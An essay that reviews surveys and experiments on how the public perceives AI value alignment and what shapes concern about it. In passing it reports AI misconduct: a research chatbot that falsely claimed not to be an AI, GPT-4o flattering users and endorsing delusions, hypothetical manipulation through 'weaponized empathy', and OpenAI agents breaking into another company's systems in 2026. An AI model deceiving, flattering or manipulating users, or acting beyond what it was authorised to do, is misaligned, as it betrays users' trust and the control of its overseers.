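Some people reject the question of whose values a machine should have because they think values belong to people. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) encountered this reaction in *ValueCompass*, which compared human values with those of five language models. The larger-sample version of their study surveyed 112 people from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, India and the United States, recruited through the online panel Prolific. Each participant considered one of four situations, in which AI helps someone write an article, supervise students, allocate public money or provide healthcare. They then agreed or disagreed that the AI should align with each of 56 values from a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, and could also mark a value as irrelevant.

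Many participants chose "irrelevant" for values such as ambition, wealth, religious devotion and enjoying life. They explained that AI isn't human and shouldn't have feelings, in comments such as "AI is robots" and "AI is coded". "AI is coded" resembles the common belief that programmers write a chatbot's behaviour line by line, but it may only mean that a machine has no desires of its own, which many specialists would accept.

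The form may have encouraged this answer. It defined wealth, for example, as having "material possessions and money", and a participant could sensibly reply that a hospital's AI doesn't need any. But the same participant might be angry if the AI recommended an expensive treatment without considering whether the patient could pay. That person would think wealth irrelevant as a goal for the AI itself but highly relevant as something for it to take into account, which is mostly what value alignment is about.

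Participants also wrote in their own words what AI should uphold. Shen and colleagues counted 28 people, a quarter of the sample, who wanted AI to remain subordinate to humans. Fairness or less bias came up 27 times and trustworthiness 19 times, followed by accuracy (10), transparency (8), privacy and security (7), helpfulness (5) and accountability (2). These counts probably show what comes to mind better than what people would reject, since someone who wrote about fairness may well care about privacy too.

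Participants also said that AI should be objective and neutral and have no opinions of its own, but neutrality is hard to put into practice without relying on some values. If Elena asks her voice assistant whether assisted dying is wrong, it can decline to take sides and describe the main arguments. Somebody must still decide which arguments are the main ones and whether a religious objection gets as much time as a medical one. Wanting AI to be subordinate to humans also leaves open whose values it should follow, since the father and the daughter are both human.

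When Shen and colleagues asked participants what should happen if an AI's decision went against their values, many wanted a person to make the decision or the system to flag it for review. Some suggested retraining or restricting the system, and others would stop using it, particularly for creative work. People who think of AI as mere code can therefore still expect it to go against their values and have ideas about how to respond. This makes it hard to argue that they are unaware of mismatch, although the questionnaire itself raised the possibility.

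The comparison with the language models is less convincing. The researchers used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1, to measure how well each model's agreement and disagreement with the values matched people's. The best model averaged 0.53 across the seven countries, and every model scored lowest for India, between 0.24 and 0.35. However, only 16 people took part in each country, four for each situation, so a few unusual participants could have changed a country's result considerably. People also agreed with more of the values than the models did, which may partly reflect a general tendency to agree with survey statements. People often endorsed national security while the models largely rejected it. Shen and colleagues call this alarming, but rejecting it may be the more sensible answer when the task is to help someone write an article.

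### Whether a machine can know a person's values

If people's values differ, one solution is for each person's AI to learn that person's values. Yun and colleagues studied how people react when a chatbot tries to do this. They recruited 20 people in their twenties through personal and professional networks. Each participant texted a chatbot called Day about daily life over several weeks, sending about 159 messages on average. Participants described jobs, friends, food and worries, and the researchers avoided asking them directly about their values in these conversations.

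Each participant then had a two-hour interview in three stages. First, they looked at a map of topics and feelings that the AI had extracted from their messages. Next, they judged the AI's attempts to answer difficult questions as they would, such as how to balance community against individual freedom. Finally, the AI filled in a 57-question values survey on their behalf, and they compared the resulting chart with one based on their own answers, without knowing which was which.

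By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. Participants liked seeing themselves from outside, and they accepted the AI's imitations of them most readily when it put things as strongly as they would have. They objected when it read too much into a passing remark, missed a cultural nuance or stereotyped them. The AI tended to overestimate how much they valued independence of thought and action and underestimate how much they valued tradition.

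They judged the charts less favourably, and only five of the 20 preferred the AI's chart to their own. At least eight of the 13 convinced participants must therefore have thought that their own answers described them better. The two opinions are compatible, since a friend can understand someone well and still describe them less accurately than they would describe themselves. But the result suggests that "AI can understand human values" is a fairly easy statement to accept, especially after a computer has explained one's character at length. The participants were also young and few, and some of the 13 who held this opinion at the end may have held it from the start.

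The result worried Yun and colleagues, who warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot understands a person's values but doesn't act in that person's interest. Suppose a chatbot has learned over several months that Elena would do anything to keep her family safe. It could use this to remind her to check the smoke alarm, or to frighten her into buying insurance she doesn't need. The second use requires just as much understanding as the first. Someone convinced that the chatbot understands her may be less likely to suspect it.

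In one exchange the researchers reproduce, Day, a chatbot they had set up to seem human, told a participant that it wasn't an AI but a friend, and joked about having better access to pizza. A chatbot that talks this way can seem warm and attentive while being dishonest about what it is, and most people would probably count that as a value mismatch if they noticed it.

The warning also complicates the idea of giving everyone an AI with their own values. VALAWAI's definition of a value-aware system requires it to abide by the values it has captured, so a manipulative chatbot would not qualify. But a user can't easily tell from a conversation whether a chatbot meets that requirement. Many of the statements in Hegemann and colleagues' questionnaire are about whether the system seems to understand the user, and a skilful manipulator could score very well on those.

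### Noticing a bad answer and understanding the problem

Critics of the fourth view can accept that users notice mismatch and still think users don't know how hard it is to prevent. The lecturer, for instance, knows that her assistant should not have refused the student. She might add a rule telling it to grant extensions after family emergencies. The next request might come from a student whose emergency is a sick dog, or from one who seems to be inventing deaths in the family, and she would need another rule. If she expects to finish the list of rules eventually, she doesn't yet understand why mismatch is hard to prevent.

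The diaries give this objection some support. Participants seldom mentioned values explicitly, and Arzberger and colleagues report that they often struggled to connect the bad responses with values. When a response was wrong, participants most often rewrote their instructions, in one case with "a bit of angry wording". This is a sensible response to a misunderstanding, and it sometimes works. But it treats the mismatch as a fault in one conversation, and no user's instructions could have undone the training that made GPT-4o flatter people in general.

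Supporters of the fourth view can reply that users often know things engineers don't. What counts as a bad answer depends on the situation, and Arzberger and colleagues argue that the people in it are best placed to recognise one. The participant who rejected the advice about people in a mental health crisis could do so without any theory of machine learning, because they knew how to treat vulnerable people in research, which an engineer might not have known.

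They can also say that disagreement about values is part of what makes alignment difficult. Yun and colleagues quote the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who thinks the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs. A person who hears about value alignment for the first time and asks "Whose values?" has already understood that part of the problem, which specialists don't always do. Hegemann and colleagues cite Smart and colleagues' review of 94 papers on value alignment, which found that 79% neither defined nor described values and 82% substituted preferences for them. It would be unfair to call the public unaware for not drawing a distinction that most of the literature doesn't draw either.

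The reply is convincing about the choice of values but has little bearing on how to make a machine follow them. Even if the family settled its quarrel and agreed that the daughter alone decides who hears about her health, engineers would still have to build a robot that acts on this when her father asks, when a cousin asks on his behalf, and when a paramedic needs an answer in ten seconds. People who think the only real dispute is over whose values a machine should follow assume that whoever wins it can get the machine they want. OpenAI and its critics agreed that a chatbot should not endorse delusions, yet GPT-4o had endorsed them.

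## What makes people more or less concerned

People who agree on what a machine should do can still differ in how much they worry that it won't do it. Researchers have tried to explain these differences by what people know about AI, how often they use it, which films they have seen, whom they trust and what has been in the news. Most of the evidence is correlational, so it shows who worries more but not what made them worry. The proposed causes also tend to occur together. Someone who uses AI every day probably knows more about it than other people and, at least in the United States, probably earns more.

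### What people know

According to the information-deficit model, people have the wrong attitude to a technology because they lack facts about it, and will change their minds once they learn them. In the usual version, people worry too much because they don't understand the technology. Abbo and Belpaeme instead thought people worried too little about robots because they didn't know that value mismatch was possible. Knowledgeable people should therefore be calmer than others if the usual version is right, and more worried if Abbo and Belpaeme are right.

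In *Are the robots taking over?* (2024), Hilliard, Kazim and Ledain defend the usual explanation, that a lack of education about AI is one of the main causes of the public's fear. They cite forecasts in which AI experts gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) gave it 0.38%. These forecasts don't quite support their conclusion, because a 3% chance of extinction would alarm many people who understood it well. The paper also didn't test whether education reduces fear.

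American opinion gives some support to both versions. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University polled 1,397 adults on how much they knew about AI, how concerned they were, and whether it would do more good or more harm in their daily lives.

| Self-rated knowledge of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned | Expect more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 50% | 79% | 54% |
| A good amount | 39% | 83% | 53% |
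| Just some | 35% | 83% | 55% |
| Hardly anything | 31% | 70% | 61% |

People who said they knew a great deal were much more likely to be very concerned than people who said they knew hardly anything. The gap was 19 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance because the margin of error for a difference between groups of this size is about 11 points. But the people who said they knew least were the most likely to expect more harm than good, although that difference could be due to chance.

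Respondents rated their own knowledge, which makes its link to concern harder to interpret. People who are already alarmed may read more about AI and then feel well informed. Those who said they knew a great deal may also tend to choose strong answers, as they were more likely to be very excited about AI too (12%, compared with 3% of those who said they knew hardly anything). College graduates and other adults were about equally likely to be very concerned (39% and 38%).

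### Experts and the public

Working on AI is a better sign of knowledge than claiming to know about it. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years. They judged how likely each development was, how risky for them personally, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad overall. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

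On average, the public rated the risk higher than the experts did (35 compared with 19) and the benefit lower (−5 compared with 15). These averages support the usual version of the information-deficit model, in which people who know less about a technology worry more about it, but the two groups differed in other ways on particular statements.

| Within ten years, AI… | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Risk, experts | Risk, public |
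|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 | −12 | 23 | 39 |
| acts according to moral concepts | 11 | −32 | 6 | 34 |
| knows my secrets | 53 | 18 | 42 | 46 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |

The public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would escape human control. The experts were much surer than the public that AI would favour some groups of people over others, and they saw more risk in this, in AI that watches people in public and in AI that writes the news by itself. Favouritism is an everyday kind of value mismatch, and the better-informed group worried about it more, as Abbo and Belpaeme would predict. The experts also thought it likely that AI would know their secrets, which the family's indiscreet robot would have to do before it could reveal any. So knowledge may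 change what people worry about more than how much they worry, shifting their concern from machines that escape control to machines that are biased or invade privacy.

These results for single statements are imprecise. Only about 25 experts rated each statement (119 × 15 ÷ 71). If their ratings of one statement varied as much as ratings did overall, the margin of error on an expert average would be about 25 points. All the gaps in likelihood in the table are larger than chance would normally produce. Among the gaps in risk, only the one for moral concepts is that large, and the others, including the one for favouritism, could be due to chance.

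Brauner and colleagues also worked out how each group combines risk and benefit into an overall judgement. With ratings from −1 to 1, their equations are:

- Public: overall value = −0.036 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit
- Experts: overall value = −0.101 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Perceived risk therefore counts for nearly twice as much with the public. The researchers make a good deal of this, but it doesn't explain why the public is more negative about AI. If the public had seen the same average risk (0.193) and benefit (0.153) as the experts but kept its own way of combining them, its overall rating would have been:

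−0.036 − 0.361 × 0.193 + 0.703 × 0.153 ≈ 0.00

The public's real average was −0.20 and the experts' was −0.04. The public is more negative because it expects more risk and less benefit, not because it is more cautious about a given risk. This is consistent with the information-deficit model, since facts could change what people expect.

However, the experts differed from the public in more than knowledge. Their median age was 36.5, compared with 51 for the public, and 78% of them were men. They had also chosen to work on AI, which people who think it useless or dangerous rarely do. By contrast, a study by Lee and colleagues, which Brauner and colleagues cite, found that people with more education and more knowledge of ChatGPT tended to see AI as riskier. Brauner and colleagues suggest that such people may be more critical.

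Facts don't always change preferences, either. Quinnipiac asked Americans to suppose it had been proven that an AI tool read medical scans more accurately than a human. Only 3% would rely on the tool alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human. Wanting both is sensible, but the 14% chose the human despite being told to assume the AI was more accurate. They may not have believed the premise, or they may have cared about something other than accuracy.

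### Films and other stories

Stories could cause worry by giving people a ready-made picture of what AI will do. Abbo and Belpaeme traced many of their participants' fears to science fiction, and Hilliard and colleagues list 17 films, from *Metropolis* to *Ex Machina*, as examples of AI as a threat. (The list includes *Short Circuit*, a comedy about a friendly robot.)

The best-known survey on the subject, *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019), predates ChatGPT. It covered 1,078 members of a British online panel. Those who had heard of AI read eight short scenarios based on common stories, four hopeful and four frightening. For each one, they said whether they had come across it, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true.

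| Story | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Think it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People rely too much on machines, which replace them at work and in relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| AI makes daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| AI provides smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| People come to prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
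| AI revolutionises medicine so that people live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The number of people who had heard a story was almost unrelated to the number it worried (the correlation between the first two columns is only about 0.03), which suggests that hearing frightening stories repeatedly isn't the main reason people worry. For example, few people had heard that humans might come to prefer AI to human company, but the idea worried as many people as the most familiar story did, so most of the people it worried must have been able to see the problem for themselves.

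This is a rough test, because it covers only eight stories, and the familiar ones differ from the unfamiliar ones in content. Comparing people who had heard a particular story with people who hadn't would be a better test. The results for men and women don't suggest that hearing these stories has a simple effect on concern either. British men were more likely than British women to have heard of computers becoming more powerful than people (48% and 39%), but in Quinnipiac's American poll, women were more likely than men to be very concerned about AI (44% and 32%).

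Cave and colleagues also asked people to describe AI as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who did, a quarter mentioned robots and 7.7% expressed anxiety, some with a single word such as "creepy". Only 14 people mentioned fiction, but films could still have influenced more of them, since people can forget that an idea came from a film.

### Seeing a mind in the machine

The intentional stance, which means explaining a robot's behaviour by its beliefs and intentions, could make people more or less worried. Abbo and Belpaeme point out that people who take this stance may assume the robot already has values, which could make them worry less. But they might instead worry more, because a machine with intentions could have bad ones.

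The German ratings fit the second possibility better. The public thought it fairly unlikely that AI would have its own consciousness within ten years (−11) or consider humans a threat (−12), but even less likely that it would act according to moral concepts (−32) or have a sense of responsibility (−41). The experts rated consciousness at −52. Compared with the experts, the public thought conscious AI more likely and moral AI less likely. The belief that machines already share people's values doesn't seem widespread, at least when people answer a questionnaire.

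The public didn't much want AI that acts according to moral concepts, rating it at −14 overall, whereas the experts rated it at +46. Participants didn't give reasons, but some may have wondered whose morals the machine would follow, and others may have thought that moral judgement should be left to people.

People may still react to a polite robot in their own kitchen differently from how they predict AI in general will behave. Researchers could test this by describing the robot's remark about the clinic differently to two randomly chosen groups. One group would read that the robot decided to tell the neighbour, and the other that its program produced the answer. If the first group worried more about what the robot might do next, that would be good evidence that attributing a mind to a machine raises concern.

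### Using AI

People who often use AI may find it less powerful than they feared, or grow fond of it. Chapman University in California asks Americans every year what they are afraid of. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), the fear that AI would harm the political process ranked third in the spring 2026 survey, and the fear that it would hurt the economy ranked seventh. People who used AI a lot were less worried. David Brancaccio of Marketplace said he couldn't tell from the data whether using AI makes people trust it or whether people who like technology are optimists to begin with.

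Money could also explain the pattern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 62% of workers in households with an income above $200,000 used AI in their jobs, compared with 11% in households below $50,000. Richer people were also less likely to expect AI to do more harm than good (41%, compared with 60% of poorer people). A lawyer who uses a chatbot to draft contracts may be relaxed about AI because she has savings, not because of anything she learned from using it.

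National trends are weak evidence about whether using chatbots reduces concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the share more concerned than excited about AI stayed at about half. Even if starting to use a chatbot made a person 10 percentage points less likely to be concerned, this 16-point rise in use would lower national concern by only 1.6 points (0.16 × 10). That is less than the margin of error in a typical Pew survey, and an alarming news story could easily cancel it out.

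The closest thing to causal evidence comes from experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which people who received flattering replies trusted the model more. Using a badly aligned chatbot can therefore make people more comfortable with it. If heavy users worry less, some may have found that their chatbot behaves well, but others may not have noticed that it behaves badly.

### Trust in the people behind AI

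Most people can't inspect an AI system, so they may judge it by the people who make it. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 5% of Americans thought the people or organisations leading AI development represented their interests, 47% thought they did not, and 46% said they didn't know enough to say.

Of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI, 29% said that its leaders did not represent their interests, compared with 64% of those who said they knew a great deal. This may help explain why people who rated their knowledge highly were more often very concerned. They may have learned more about the companies rather than about how machines go wrong. Quinnipiac did not publish a breakdown of concern by trust in AI's leaders, so it isn't clear how closely distrust and concern are related.

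Feeling powerless may add to the distrust. In the British survey by Cave and colleagues, 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. When asked why, one person wrote that "companies will go ahead regardless of what the individual thinks". Others blamed the government or said nobody could stop technology from advancing.

### Party and age

Democrats express more concern than Republicans about AI in general. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they were very concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives similar figures for September, when 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

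The partisan difference seems to reverse when the question is about machines taking over. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered voters between 28 February and 2 March 2026, in which 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The figure was 58% among Republicans and 63% among very conservative voters, so Democrats and independents together must have been less concerned than average. The question about control is the closest of these questions to value mismatch, so the general questions don't show that Democrats worry more about value mismatch. Democrats' greater unease may be partly about who is in charge, since 54% of them said that AI's leaders didn't represent their interests, compared with 35% of Republicans.

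This may also be why Travis M.'s study for the website Clearer Thinking, *What's scaring people about AI?*, found no statistically significant effect of political views on overall concern. The study covered 16 worries, including misinformation, scams and authoritarian control. If the left worries more about some of them and the right about others, the differences could cancel out in the total.

Age now makes little difference to how worried Americans are. In Quinnipiac's poll, 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned. But young people used to be less worried. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* cites Pew figures showing that the share of under-30s who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026, a larger rise than among all adults.

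Generation Z's answers don't fit well with the idea that people fear AI because it is unfamiliar. Its members rated their knowledge of AI more highly than any other generation did, with 64% claiming to know a great deal or a good amount, compared with 29% of baby boomers. They were also the most pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting AI to reduce the number available. Many of them are looking for their first job, which could explain why their mood has changed even if their views on machines' values have not.

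### The news of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, giving the public a real example of machines doing something their makers hadn't authorised. If knowing that machines' actions can differ from what people want makes people more concerned, concern should have been higher in polls taken after the news than in polls taken before it.

The difference must be large enough to rule out chance. Suppose a pollster finds that 36% of a random sample of 1,300 people are worried in the spring, and that 39% of a new sample of the same size are worried in the autumn. The margin of error on the change is:

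1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,300 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,300) ≈ 0.037

The margin of error is 3.7 points, so a rise of 3 points could be due to chance. Adjusting the samples to match the population would widen the margin.

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points after adjustment. If the September poll's margin was similar, the margin on the change is 3.3 × √2, or about 4.7 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of nearly 7 points to a rise of nearly 3.

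A much larger rise came before the summer's news, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11% over the same period, so much of the increase may have come from people who had been undecided. The share expecting fewer jobs rose even more, from 56% to 70%.

YouGov, however, reported in September that concern was rising quickly. The two results are compatible, because YouGov asked how serious the risks of AI were, while Quinnipiac asked about daily life. Someone who read about the break-in might well decide that AI was more dangerous without expecting it to harm them in their daily life. Members of YouGov's opt-in panel may also follow the news more closely than other people.

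Even a clear rise would not prove that the break-in caused it, since people were hearing about layoffs, data centres and elections at the same time. The jump in Pew's figures between December 2022 and August 2023 is hard to attribute to one cause for the same reason, because ChatGPT had just come out and people were both trying it and reading about it. Brauner and colleagues cite a study of newspaper headlines by Sanguinetti and Palomo, who found that coverage of AI increased after the launch and became more negative. The negative coverage may have made readers more worried, or editors may have been responding to worries readers already had.

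Repeating a survey with identical questions would at least remove differences in wording. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two rounds of such a survey, with 1,330 American adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The second round ended on 19 July, before most of the news about OpenAI's agents, so the two rounds could be a good baseline for a third. Interviewing the same people again would be better still, because researchers could then see whether those who followed the story became more worried than those who didn't.

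### Testing the effect of information

Field's experiment found that reading about alignment had no clear effect on AI experts' concern, but it had only about 22 people for each reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two groups, when about half the people in each are concerned, an experiment needs:

n = 2 × 0.25 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people in each group

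With 22 people in each group, the same formula gives a smallest detectable difference of about 42 points. Field's design was somewhat more sensitive because he asked for people's opinions before and after the reading, but he could still have missed an effect that would matter a great deal in a national poll.

The choice of readings matters as much as the number of participants. If one group reads about the robot that reveals the daughter's visit to the clinic and another reads about gardening, a difference in worry between them might only mean that any story about a misbehaving robot is alarming. A third group could read about a robot that breaks down and drops a tray of glasses. If the first group worried more than the third, the extra worry would come from learning that a robot can work properly and still do something its owners think is wrong.

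Researchers should also measure more than general concern about AI, which is already high and may have little room to rise. They could ask people what might go wrong with a home robot that was working properly, and whether its maker could prevent this by adding a few rules. Some people might become better informed but no more worried, and others might become less worried about a robot uprising and more worried about robots that gossip. Asking the same questions a month later would help separate lasting concern from the immediate effect of reading an unsettling story.

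## Whether awareness changes what people buy and use

Abbo and Belpaeme wanted researchers to educate the people who buy home robots as well as those who build them. This fits a common argument that people who don't know a robot could act against their values won't pay more for one that respects them, so a company gains little by spending money on value awareness. If the argument is right, teaching people about value mismatch should lead to better robots.

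But knowledge alone won't make anyone buy a better robot. Buyers must notice that some robots respect their values and others don't, care enough to pay for the difference, and be able to tell which robot is which. Suppose a company has 1,000 potential customers and would earn an extra €100 from each one who chose a value-aware version. If 40% notice the problem, half of those would pay to avoid it, and half of those can recognise a robot that does, the company earns:

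1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × €100 = €10,000

Making all 1,000 people aware of the problem would raise this to €25,000. If the feature cost €50,000 to develop, the company would still lose money. It would break even only if every buyer could also recognise the better robot.

Companies have reasons other than pressure from buyers to improve their products. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o even though users tend to rate flattery highly. The argument is about how much pressure buyers exert, so it could be right even if some companies behave well without that pressure.

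### Whether people notice

Many people seem to assume that an AI system shares their preferences. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025), people made economic decisions, such as how much risk to take or how much money to share. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a human user's behalf, and earned a bonus if they came close. For every decision, their average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict choices similar to their own.

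The researchers describe what a person expects the AI to choose with this formula:

expected choice = ρ × own choice + (1 − ρ) × average person's choice + r × AI's bias

The bias is the difference between the AI's choice and the average person's. Someone with accurate expectations has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Suppose Elena would give €20 of a €100 bonus to charity and the average person would give €40. A chatbot acting for her would give €60, so its bias is €20. If ρ and r are both 0.5, she expects it to give 10 + 20 + 10 = €40. The chatbot would give €40 more than she would, but she expects it to give only €20 more.

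People who underestimate the mismatch may let an AI system make too many decisions for them. A paper by He and colleagues shows that improving the system can make them worse off. Suppose making a decision herself takes Elena effort worth €10, while the chatbot's mistakes would cost her €30. She underestimates that cost at €12, so she decides for herself. An improved chatbot's mistakes would cost her €20, which she underestimates at €8. She now lets it decide and loses €20 instead of €10.

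Experience with AI didn't make participants' predictions noticeably more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that newer models may be closer to what people expect, but they think people will go on projecting their own preferences onto AI. The participants made their predictions without seeing GPT-4o's answers, so the experiment doesn't contradict the diaries in which users recognised bad answers. But it suggests that someone choosing a product before trying it will see little reason to pay for better alignment.

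VALAWAI's researchers have tested whether people notice value awareness in robots. In *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025) sat 17 students and researchers at Ghent University between two Furhat robots, which have a humanlike head with a projected face. Both robots described pictures. One linked each picture to human experience, saying for example how wonderful it is to have someone taking care of you, while the other remarked on things like the pastel colours. At the end, the researchers defined value awareness and asked participants which robot had more of it.

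Fourteen of the 17 participants picked the intended robot. Guessing would produce at least 14 correct answers only about 0.6% of the time, so participants could evidently tell the two robots apart. They also rated the intended robot as more loyal, by 4.29 to 3.82 on a six-point scale, but no more caring or fair. But they answered the question about value awareness only after hearing a definition, so it isn't clear how many would have thought of the difference in those terms.

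Noticing the difference had little visible effect on whose advice they followed. In the main task, participants chose which of two words better described a set of pictures, heard each robot's choice, and could then change their answer. The researchers had picked pictures that both words fitted about equally well. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Who disagreed with the participant | Trials | Answers changed |
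|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | 87 | 0 |
| Only the value-aware robot | 106 | 3 |
| Only the other robot | 98 | 1 |
| Both robots | 66 | 15 |

A difference of three changes to one is far too small to show a preference. The test was also weak because participants chose at least the first seven of their 21 words before they had heard the robots describe pictures differently. The two robots were much more persuasive when they agreed than either was alone, and participants gave way in nearly a quarter of the trials where they agreed. Pusceddu and colleagues warn that somebody could use this influence to manipulate people, but also suggest that robots could use it to make people think twice before falling for a scam.

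### Whether people care about the difference

People object when a robot's behaviour goes against their values. In *Evaluating human perception of value-laden decisions made by a humanoid robot*, Ciupinska, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) had the humanoid robot iCub describe 30 household situations to participants. Each situation involved an action that violated privacy, freedom or social norms to some degree. Participants were least willing to accept violations of social norms and most willing to accept restrictions on freedom. The order was the same when a human described the situations instead.

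People may therefore judge a robot much as they would a human, which takes no technical knowledge. The ranking is less certain because it depends on the examples. If the norm violations were very rude and the restrictions on freedom only mildly annoying, people could reject the violations more often without caring more about norms in general. Participants also didn't have to give up money or convenience for a better-behaved robot.

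Research on self-driving cars provides the best-known evidence that people can approve of a machine's values and still not want to buy it. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys, with 1,928 American participants in total, about rare emergencies in which a car must either kill pedestrians or sacrifice its passenger. A car that minimises deaths would sacrifice one passenger to save ten pedestrians, while a self-protective car would always save its passenger.

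In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in the later surveys, participants gave much lower ratings when they thought about buying a car that would sacrifice its passenger. The ratings below are medians out of 100.

| Survey | What participants rated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (182 people) | The most moral programming, from always protecting the passenger (0) to minimising deaths (100) | 85 |
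| 3 (259 people) | Likelihood of buying a self-protective car, with a family member in mind | 50 |
| 3 | Likelihood of buying a car that minimises deaths, with a family member in mind | 19 |
| 4 (267 people) | Morality of a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people | 50 |
| 4 | Comfort with other people having that car | 50 |
| 4 | Likelihood of buying that car themselves | 33 |
| 6 (393 people) | Likelihood of buying a car if the government did not regulate these decisions | 59 |
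| 6 | Likelihood of buying a car if the government required it to minimise deaths | 21 |

These participants knew about the problem and exactly what each car would do, because the researchers had told them. They were reluctant to buy the car that minimises deaths because its owner takes the risk while other people get most of the benefit.

Suppose a million people each own a car and also walk, and each car has a one-in-a-million chance per year of having to choose between its one passenger and ten pedestrians. About ten people die each year if every car protects its passenger, but about one dies if every car minimises deaths, which makes everyone ten times safer. Whatever other people buy, though, a buyer who chooses a self-protective car avoids the one-in-a-million risk of being sacrificed by it. The extra danger falls on ten pedestrians, who are very unlikely to include the buyer. If all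 million people reason this way, about ten of them die each year instead of one.

A law could solve this, but most participants didn't want one. In the fifth survey, average support for legally requiring such sacrifices peaked at about 40 out of 100, when the car would save ten people. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that such a law could lead to more deaths overall, because people would put off buying self-driving cars, which might prevent many ordinary accidents.

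*Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) challenges this pessimism by reinterpreting the third survey. Participants who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimises deaths, and most cars carry only one person. This argument is fair for trips but weaker for purchases, since a parent who usually drives alone may still choose a car with the children in mind. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017) reports that people's choices in a virtual driving study were mostly consistent with minimising harm. But swerving into a virtual wall carries no real risk, and neither work repeated the test of what people would buy.

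The original surveys were also hypothetical, since nobody could buy either car. The participants earned 25 cents each and were not a representative sample. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinions on such a new issue may change. The large gap between approving of a car and wanting it is more convincing than the exact ratings.

The dilemma also applies to only some kinds of value alignment. A family that buys a discreet robot protects its own secrets, so knowing about the risk could well make it willing to pay. A chatbot that tells its user to apologise is more like the car that minimises deaths, because much of the benefit goes to the friend who gets the apology. Telling people about flattery might therefore raise sales of honest chatbots less than telling them about indiscretion would raise sales of discreet robots.

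### What people say they would pay

Researchers have measured how much people would pay for privacy more often than how much they would pay for value alignment in general. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Each user chose one of two imaginary subscriptions, or neither, six times. The subscriptions differed in price, whether people reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content.

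Zou estimated that users would pay $11.20 a month to avoid human review of their conversations. They would pay less to keep the conversations out of training, and would pay more when the task was sensitive. To estimate what a feature was worth, Zou divided its effect on a plan's appeal by the effect of adding a dollar to the monthly price. For example, using invented scores, if human review lowered a plan's score by 0.56 and each extra dollar lowered it by 0.05, avoiding review would be worth 0.56 ÷ 0.05, or $11.20 a month.

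The estimate leaves out the times when people chose neither plan, so it probably overstates what users as a whole would pay. It also comes from choices in which people didn't spend any money. In the same survey, only 25% of ChatGPT's users said they had a personal paid plan. Someone who pays nothing for an assistant may sincerely prefer the more private of two paid plans, but a company can't count on $11.20 a month from that person.

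Zou also found the closest thing to direct support for the demand argument. Nearly all users were concerned about privacy, but whether they protected themselves depended more on whether they knew how their assistant's maker used conversations for training. This suggests that informing concerned people can lead them to act. But people who already want to protect themselves are more likely to look up the policy, which may explain some of their knowledge. Changing a privacy setting is also much easier than judging a chatbot's values.

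*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay for AI agents in different parts of life. Those with greater trust in AI were more likely to be willing to pay a monthly fee (odds ratio 1.52). For someone with a 50% chance of being willing to pay, an increase of that size would raise the chance to about 60%. Among people who would pay something, trust had no clear relation to the amount. The median was $8.99 a month for help at work, $5 for running a household and $2 for emotional support, where flattery might do particular harm.

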